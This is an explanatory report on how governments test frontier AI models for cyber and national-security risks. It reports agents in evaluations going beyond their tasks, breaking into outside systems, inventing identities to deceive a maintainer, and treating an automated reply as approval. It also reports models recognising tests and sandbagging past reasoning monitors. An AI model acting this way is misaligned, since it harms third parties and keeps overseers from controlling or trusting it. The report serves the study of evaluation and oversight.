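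Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

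Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in real life. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and no human defenders were watching the network. UK AISI had turned off a Windows password-protection feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

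The most important flaw was a router configuration error that let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without passwords. UK AISI had meant them to break in from outside first. The results therefore show what these models can do once an attacker has a foothold, but are much weaker evidence of whether the models could gain one. The institute plans to fix the error and test both starting points separately.

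Lack of internet access also held the models back, and UK AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. It describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' general ability to attack networks, but the router error means they may do worse on the test as UK AISI intended it.

OpenAI responded that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The safeguards matter a great deal to anyone judging whether the product is safe to sell, but less to a government preparing for attackers who will have similar models without them. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capabilities during 2027. It considers it possible, and perhaps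 likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, though it does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

UK AISI had expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of the institute's easier simulations, which had a built-in weakness, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second. Then, the first time UK AISI used Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. The success rate can no longer separate them, so the institute can compare them only by time and cost until it builds a harder test.

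### Why a short test may understate a model

The Zero Energy results show that a model's measured success can depend heavily on how long testers let it run. If UK AISI had ended each run after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure in at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs. With an eight-hour limit, it would have recorded a failure in at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. A testing period of a few days is long enough for many runs in parallel, but it leaves little time to study the failures, improve the tools and try again. CAISI's experience with ChatGPT Agent suggests that this extra work can completely change the conclusion.

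Different testers can also get different results from the same model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reviews the outside evaluations in OpenAI's system card. UK AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier of cyber capability, while Irregular, a cyber evaluation company, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In biology, OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline, but the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements. Some of this disagreement probably arises because the tests measure different things. Even so, a government that had commissioned only one of these evaluations could have misjudged the model's capabilities.

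More worryingly, the model may recognise the test. OpenAI's system card states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra, which was already good at detecting tests. A model that detects a test could behave better than it would in ordinary use. It could also hide its capabilities by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Developers may not notice when a model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could do this without being caught by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade those monitors, so the experiment does not show that it would do so unprompted. But it does show that innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model tried to perform well.

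Mowshowitz thinks sandbagging best explains GPT-6.2 Astra's uneven results in biology, whether or not the model did so consciously. This is only a reasonable suspicion, since a model trying its best can easily score unevenly across tests of different skills. Deciding between these explanations would take deeper access than most testers get. Testers could compare the model with earlier versions from the same training run, look in its internal workings for signs that it recognizes tests, or train it further on the task and see whether its score jumps. The developer's records of when the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested would also help.

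### Developers' worries about leaks and trade secrets

Each increase in access adds to the developer's risk. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without paying for its development and remove its safeguards. Details of the architecture or training data could help a rival, and a description of the filters could help people bypass them. An intruder could also tamper with the model. Hurel and colleagues report that these concerns have made developers cautious and that access policies vary widely between companies, with some allowing almost no outside access to unreleased models.

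The RUSI framework replaces a general argument about openness with a more specific question: which kind of access creates which risk? It lists seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities by someone who never obtains the weights
- manipulation of the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work is over

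The paper then uses a matrix to give each combination of access and risk an indicative severity rating, and matches the risks with technical, procedural or contractual protections. Each protection is the responsibility of the developer, the evaluator or both. Most apply familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date.

This approach could resolve many disputes without developers handing over the weights. A team testing a filter needs the filter's scores and an unguarded version of the model, but it can use both on the developer's servers. A team looking for signs of test recognition may need to see the model's internal workings, which it could do on the developer's premises. In the 2025 work, neither company reported giving a government its weights, yet both testers found serious weaknesses.

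Hurel and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to adopt common names for levels of access, agree on shared security standards and update the framework as threats change. Their severity ratings come from workshops, not records of actual leaks, so they are best treated as informed guesses. Google supported the project. The framework covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. A government institute can vet its staff and work in classified facilities, which should reassure developers, but a company may still worry that what it shares for testing will later reach a regulator.

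None of the framework's seven risks covers a model attacking third parties during testing. The report came out in May 2026, and within three months this risk had become one of the main reasons for developers to be careful about outside testing.

### When models under test reached outside systems

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cyber evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, after a configuration error left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super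 Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that by the end of September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case and Meta had disclosed one too. Australia's prime minister had also confirmed by then that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files.

UK AISI's own incident, also in July, is the most useful for working out what governments need to know, because the institute published so much about it. UK AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human had prevented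 it.

The number of runs matters as much as the number of incidents. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. The true difference between the models may be smaller than it appears, because the runs were not independent: one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. An evaluator told only that a model had misbehaved 17 times would not know how many runs were involved or whether they had affected each other.

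Investigators also need the exact instructions and settings. Some of UK AISI's prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. This mistake does not fully explain the incident, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. UK AISI had never told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

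A government should also ask how the developer noticed an incident. UK AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and the team stopped the tests within an hour. But UK AISI had no system for watching the agents' behaviour as they worked, and some of the activity dated from three days earlier. An organisation with weaker monitoring might have reported no incident. UK AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It would be useful for developers to do the same and report what they find, including failed attempts.

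Governments can use this information to design better tests. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI put the model in a simulation where it could attack software outside the scope of its task without affecting real systems. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive developers, much as the agent in July had. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked others.

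GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

UK AISI thinks the main weakness of these results is that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. This could bias the results in either direction, because a model might behave well if it thinks someone is watching or attack freely if it thinks nobody real will suffer. Records from real incidents are valuable partly because they show what models did when the consequences were real, though even in July UK AISI could not be sure what the agents believed.

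Ticong reports that Anthropic ran its own simulations and found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. UK AISI had recorded most of the original misbehaviour, but it could not test Mythos 5.1 before release, so it had no chance to check the claimed improvement while the launch could still be delayed.

The incidents have already made outside testing more restrictive. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment. UK AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works. These precautions are sensible, but they make the tests somewhat less realistic, since a real attacker would have internet access.

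Sharing incident data promptly could help organisations avoid repeating each other's mistakes. UK AISI left internet access on because it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. A detailed warning from a developer whose agents had already reached outside systems might have prompted it to reconsider sooner. Most of this reporting is currently voluntary, and it covers only behaviour that somebody has already seen. UK AISI regards finding new kinds of failure before they happen as an urgent, unsolved problem.

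## How can threats be studied that no partner company's model poses?

The testing that CAISI and UK AISI do with OpenAI and Anthropic begins when a developer hands over a model. A hostile government that trains a model for its own use will never hand it over, and neither will a criminal group that retrains a downloaded one. Zelikow and colleagues describe two scopes of work, and the wider one includes such models. An adversary might build a narrow system for a single harmful task, or train a model of ordinary design on data that no AI company holds.

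A model like that could do badly on every general benchmark and still be dangerous. To study it, a government has to either obtain it, which is easy only if the weights are public, or build something similar.

### What companies would have to supply

A company that trained a model to attack power grids could not sell it, would have to protect it from theft and would lack intelligence on whether adversaries were building anything similar. Governments may have that intelligence, but in 2024 they lacked the technical teams and infrastructure for this kind of evaluation, according to Zelikow and colleagues.

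A company's most valuable contribution would be a general-purpose model to start from. An adversary would probably start from one too, because adapting a capable model costs far less than training one from scratch. Government staff could add the secret data themselves, but they would want the developer's training software and some engineers who know how to use it. Further training is easy to do badly, and if the retrained model turned out weak because of the team's mistakes, officials might wrongly conclude that the threat was small.

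Those engineers are hard to borrow because many come from abroad, which can make security clearance slow or impossible. Every training run for the government also takes chips away from the company's own products. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that companies could create subsidiaries for national security work, though they admit this would be expensive and might fragment the organisation.

A government can study some of these threats without a company's help by using open-weight models. It can download GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, remove the model's refusals and retrain it without asking anybody. Criminals can do the same, so the modified model is a fairly realistic example of what they could build today. But open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, so a government that wants to know what its enemies could build next year needs a frontier developer's help.

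### What exists and what is only planned

CAISI's agreements with developers already allow classified testing, although NIST did not say in May how many of the centre's evaluations were classified. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce provides knowledge that CAISI lacks. But it is an advisory group, so a government that wanted to build an adversary's model would still need a laboratory.

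American intelligence agencies are becoming more involved in testing AI models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the National Security Agency was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has built a cluster of AI chips called the Ultra Dense Environment. It uses the cluster to check models for its own work, such as deciding where satellites should point, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*.

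In May the Department of War (the Pentagon) also agreed with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June memorandum. Once a commercial model runs beside classified data, retraining it on that data is easier. But the stated aim is to give soldiers better tools, and imitating an enemy's AI would be a separate project.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, commits the government to less on a test range than Nguyen and Horowitz suggest. It gives officials 90 days to write a roadmap for secure computing. The roadmap "should include" such a range if Congress provides the money. That deadline fell in early September, and the government has not publicly announced a site, a budget or an opening date.

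Even a finished range might not serve this purpose, because most of the memorandum concerns AI that American forces will use themselves. The provisions closest to what Zelikow and colleagues wanted are about intelligence and research. The director of national intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technology that threatens the United States. Several agencies must also form partnerships with willing companies, mainly to protect American models from theft and copying. These partnerships may include security research that industry "cannot undertake alone". No published provision requires anyone to build a replica of an adversary's model, though the classified annex that the memorandum called for might do so.

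Zelikow and colleagues thought that President Biden's October 2024 memorandum clearly envisaged this kind of work, and they expected the incoming administration to reaffirm it. Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. Biden's memorandum had made CAISI's predecessor a hub for classified work across the agencies, but the new memorandum's section on AI threats omits CAISI, as Hindustan Times reported.

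The Energy Department's national laboratories are probably the most likely place for this work. In 2024 Zelikow and colleagues saw signs of a build-up at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and perhaps at Lawrence Livermore in California. Under the new memorandum, the department must develop AI for national security through its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. It is not publicly known whether either laboratory trains models to imitate an enemy. Any such work would be secret, so the public record is weak evidence either way.

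### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the clearest public case of testing a developer outside the partnership. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate China's most advanced models and publish the results. CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models that September, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). It next tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

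None of this required the developers' cooperation. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai's service. It then reproduced two of the developer's published results to check it had set up the model correctly.

Outsiders have to do this testing because Chinese developers publish little of their own. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result tied to the specific model, and nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

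| Model and date of report | Tests | Selected result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | 19 benchmarks, including hijacking and jailbreaks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Eight capability benchmarks, and censorship in four languages | 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
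| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Nine capability benchmarks | About 32% on CTF-Archive, a harder set of hacking puzzles, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Nine capability benchmarks, hijacking and safeguards | 39.3% on CTF-Archive, against 70.5% for GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with UK AISI) | Exploit development and an attack on a simulated company network | 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for the leading American models |

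CAISI combines its benchmarks into one figure using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro would fail it about 93% of the time.

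This works well for ranking general-purpose models, but it would be a poor way to spot a model that an adversary had trained to do one harmful thing very well. The formula gives each model a single ability score across all the tasks in the set, and such a model would fail most of the other tasks and score low. CAISI's separate cyber scores reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a model could be excellent at attacking one kind of industrial equipment and mediocre at everything else in the cyber tests.

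The series does show the value of independent tests that developers have not seen. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included private ones, found it level with a model eight months old. GLM-5.2 came within about two points of the best American scores on three public mathematics tests. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 41.7 against Mythos Preview's 80.1. That contrast may partly reflect mathematics tests that have become too easy to distinguish between the models.

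Much of CAISI's testing of Chinese models evaluated product safety, meaning the danger to the people who use them. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material it was working on. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A company choosing a model should care about both findings, but they reveal little about what the Chinese military could do with one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also used the first report for promotion, citing it as proof that "American AI dominates".

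The joint test of Kimi K3 comes closer to evaluating a threat. NIST reports that K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives those models' overall average as 76%. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. NIST concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a foothold and told it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot was about to publish the weights, so the test gave early warning about a model that anyone with enough hardware would soon be able to run.

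CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2, so it could have gone further and removed the trained-in refusals itself. Retraining can also make a model much more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on one independent index of general ability. Moonshot has far more skill and computing power than most attackers, but a hostile state could have started from the same K3 weights. CAISI had not published an assessment of K3.1 Pro by early December.

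Hidden behaviour is harder to test for. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A model could, in principle, behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase or target. The committee's report has one annex on Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified. Government intelligence about a developer could show testers where to look, which no benchmark does.

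CAISI is also acquiring better tests for dangerous knowledge. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests. Unlike CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2, DualChem measures whether the answers are right. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question's potential for harmful use. Because the questions are secret, the government could use them on a foreign model, or one it had built itself, without worrying that they were in the model's training data.

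### The argument for building dangerous models

Testing published weights cannot reveal what a hostile state has trained in secret, so Zelikow and colleagues want defenders to build harmful models and learn the warning signs from them.

They give no example of such a sign, but suppose analysts suspect that a hostile state is training a model to find flaws in railway signalling. A defensive team trains a similar model and records which data mattered, how much computing it took and how well the model worked. If the model needed a large collection of signalling software, agencies could watch for anyone gathering it. If it needed only public data and a week on rented chips, agencies would have almost nothing to watch for, and the railways should start repairing their systems at once. The team could also use its model to check whether the repairs worked.

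The essay's comparison with vaccine research in high-containment laboratories supports the case for doing such work under strict government rules. The comparison fits the risk of escape less well. Unlike a virus, which can spread by itself, a stolen model does nothing until someone runs it. But because a model is a file, a thief can copy it unnoticed and pass it to thousands of people, and the laboratory would have no way to get it back.

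Biology is not an encouraging precedent for oversight, either. Zelikow and colleagues themselves write that attempts to improve oversight of highly risky research have been disappointing, even in the United States. AI laboratories that adopted biology's containment practices might also end up with its weak oversight.

Whether the work is justified depends on what the team builds. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.2 and retraining it on public virology papers adds little danger, because anyone with the hardware and some skill can already do it, so the case for letting a public institute do it is very strong. Training a frontier model on classified records of successful attacks is much harder to justify, because it could create something that exists nowhere else. The essay's general argument that such work is necessary is not enough here. The officials who approve it should have specific intelligence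 that an adversary is doing something similar.

### Theft, accidents, leaks and rivals

A government model built to cause harm would be an obvious target for the states it was meant to defend against. RAND researchers grade AI security in levels, and Level 5 is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable of those states. Zelikow and colleagues expect the work to need Level 5 and quote RAND's view that this level "does not seem feasible without significant government assistance".

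RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for such a facility. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the critical components behave as intended. RAND thinks proven technology is good enough to build these centres now and recommends them for national security work, but its next step is detailed design and prototypes.

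The design protects trained models while they run, but a team building a dangerous model also has to train it, which means bringing in large amounts of data and repeatedly saving new weights. The fixed software and very limited connections in RAND's centres also make elicitation harder, because testers like to try new tools. A government would need a training facility with comparable protection, and work there would probably be slow.

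A team that trains a model to attack needs stricter rules to prevent accidents than it would for ordinary testing. The agents that acted against real people during UK AISI's tests in July 2026 ran on models whose developers had trained them to behave well. A model trained to attack would not have even that restraint. The team should therefore never connect it to the internet, and should let it attack only copies of real systems. Automatic monitoring should stop any run in which the model goes beyond its assigned targets. It also makes sense to start with a small model and a narrow skill, and to move to something stronger only after checking that the containment held.

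Knowledge of how a model was trained is harder to contain than its weights. Someone who learns which data turned an ordinary model into a good attacker could save an adversary months of failed experiments without stealing a file. Laboratories can limit this risk by vetting staff, restricting the complete training recipe to a few people and giving outsiders the countermeasure without the recipe. But engineers on loan from companies take what they know back to their employers. The June memorandum would increase the number of people with such knowledge by creating a reserve of outside AI experts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) points out that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve will work or on what terms the government could draw on private knowledge.

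Containment does least to reassure rival governments. A government that discovers an American laboratory training AI to cause terrible harm has no good way to tell whether the purpose is defensive, and may speed up its own programme in response. The White House memorandum that plans the test range also includes a pledge of "technical overmatch" against adversaries, which gives such a government reason for suspicion. The National Security Agency's growing role in testing could add to that suspicion, since part of the agency's job is getting into foreign networks.

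Washington could announce that the programme exists, forbid the laboratory to pass its models to units that carry out attacks, and let allied staff work inside it. Those rules would probably convince allies, but China could not check compliance, and inspections would expose the secrets the laboratory was protecting. Zelikow and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and such agreements depended on shared views of what each side could verify.

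The best protection against all of these risks is to build few such models. Before building one, a team should have to show that no existing model can answer its question and name the countermeasure the answer would help to make. It should delete the weights when the work is done, because a stored model remains worth stealing long after it stops being useful to defenders.

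## How do test results become defences, and how much time is there?

When testers find that a model can do something dangerous, somebody still has to build a defence and get it to the people at risk. The time available depends mostly on how soon attackers get a model with the same ability. How long the defence takes varies by field. An AI company can put a new filter on its own product quickly, but a flaw in widely used software stays dangerous until thousands of organisations have installed the fix.

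### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at attacking software for general release. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). About 50 organisations had access at first, and on June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

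The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine.

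Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw described in the model's report, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it. Anthropic normally publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

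By May 22 the model had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical severity, but most were still waiting to be checked, reported or patched. Reviewers had checked 1,752 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the rating. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

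The backlog had grown by November. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, audited Anthropic's public figures for a report covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By then the model had found 37,966 possible flaws of all severities. Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,276 that were valid and distinct, and marked 217 (about 4%) as fixed. Since Garrity's previous audit in September, the ledger had gained 4,613 entries and 15 fixes, and at that pace clearing the backlog would take decades.

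The ledger probably undercounts fixes, because some projects repair flaws without announcing it. It also leaves out much of what partners repair in their own products. But the bottleneck seems real. Anthropic also reports that in three weeks, companies using its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model. That is nearly ten times as many as the ledger showed after seven months, although the flaws may have been less serious. Anthropic attributes the difference to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

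Bad reports use up the volunteers' time too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He had analysed 34 by early November, and 19 of those were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, and it now offers a scanner that maintainers can run themselves. Both get information out faster but leave the maintainers to check it.

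OpenAI's comparable programme, Daybreak, gives vetted security researchers access to GPT-5.6 Sol. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, by Hacktron, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, credits Daybreak with much of the recent high-profile research. Google has worked on both finding and fixing flaws. In 2025 its Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite, a very common database program, after the company's threat analysts saw signs that attackers were preparing to use it. That October, Google DeepMind reported that another agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with human researchers reviewing the patches. Maintainers have much less to do when an agent's report comes with a tested patch.

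### The government's clearinghouse

If 200 organisations scan the same open-source code with the same model, a maintainer may receive many reports of the same flaw. More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse was to divide up the scanning, confirm flaws, and coordinate repairs in order of priority, with AI companies and infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily.

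The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on July 14. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives reports, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Government and industry engineers then confirm the flaws, decide which are most urgent and work on fixing them. In August the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched software that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that pass open a case in the agency's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

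It is hard to tell what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House (2026) announced in July that the programme had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but neither that announcement nor the August launch gave any figures. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems about right, since sorting and ranking reports would save maintainers a lot of time. However, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs and cannot order a company to make one.

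The main legal protections for companies that share information with the clearinghouse come from a 2015 law that Congress had authorised only until September 30, 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A senior official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. The Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

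### The PHP fixes of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 a developer working for the PHP Foundation, which looks after the language, noticed signs that PHP could corrupt its own data in memory when a web request used too much memory. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) reports that nobody had shown that an attacker could exploit the problem, and that the proposed repairs risked breaking other programs. The security team could not reach the consensus it wanted, and the work stalled.

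On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began an audit of PHP. One of its researchers, using GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak, found that the old problem could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Calif reported this on August 11, 12 days after the audit began, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. The maintainers then made the fix their top priority but did not release it until October 21, 71 days after the report.

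During those weeks, other researchers reported more ways to attack the same weakness. From July onwards, the team also had to handle more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports. The foundation's only full-time employee is its executive director, and most of its 14 contractors work part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). The foundation has called the delay since 2024 a structural failure and is changing its rules so that a majority can settle such disputes.

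The release went badly. *PHP2Shell*, by Fastly, a company that filters traffic for many websites, gives a timeline in UTC. On October 20 the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online, without technical details, and the PHP project brought the release forward by a day to 14:00 on October 21. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. At 07:41 on October 21 Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, published software containing it, so attackers could study the patch before most defenders could install it.

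Fastly had already seen the first scanning tool named after the flaws at 03:59, ten hours before the official release. Chainguard's early publication therefore did not start the scanning, though it may have helped some attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not install the patch to take their systems offline. The Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took websites down as a precaution, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

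Installing the fix took even longer. On November 19, 29 days after the release, more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers still lacked it, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that nearly 73% of PHP installations ran unsupported versions. Unusually, the PHP project published minimal fixes for three old versions, but some servers ran even older ones.

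The damage has been limited so far. About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Suspected Chinese hackers breached a network with ties to the US government, according to Cybernews. Some experts now think people overestimated the threat, because an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target. That is a fair point about these two flaws, but slow patching is still a concern, because attackers with an easier exploit would have found the same unpatched servers.

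### Nuclear filters and DNA screening

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, have built a classifier that looks for conversations in which people seek help with nuclear weapons. Users do not have to install this defence.

Each side had information it couldn't share. The NNSA knows which questions would worry a weapons expert, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic has users' conversations, which are private. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, to separate weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic built the classifier from this list, and the partners tested it on several hundred artificial conversations.

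Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations, missing about one in 20, and flagged none of the harmless ones. But the test used only a few hundred conversations, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the scale of Claude's traffic, that rate would produce more false alarms than reviewers could check.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons for ordinary reasons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A further step, which examined several flagged conversations together, cleared these as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's testing team, who did not know it was running.

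A developer can update such a filter for every user at once, which is a big advantage over a software patch. But the filter works only on conversations that pass through the developer's systems, so it loses much of its value once open-weight models match the developer's, while a patch still works whatever model the attacker uses.

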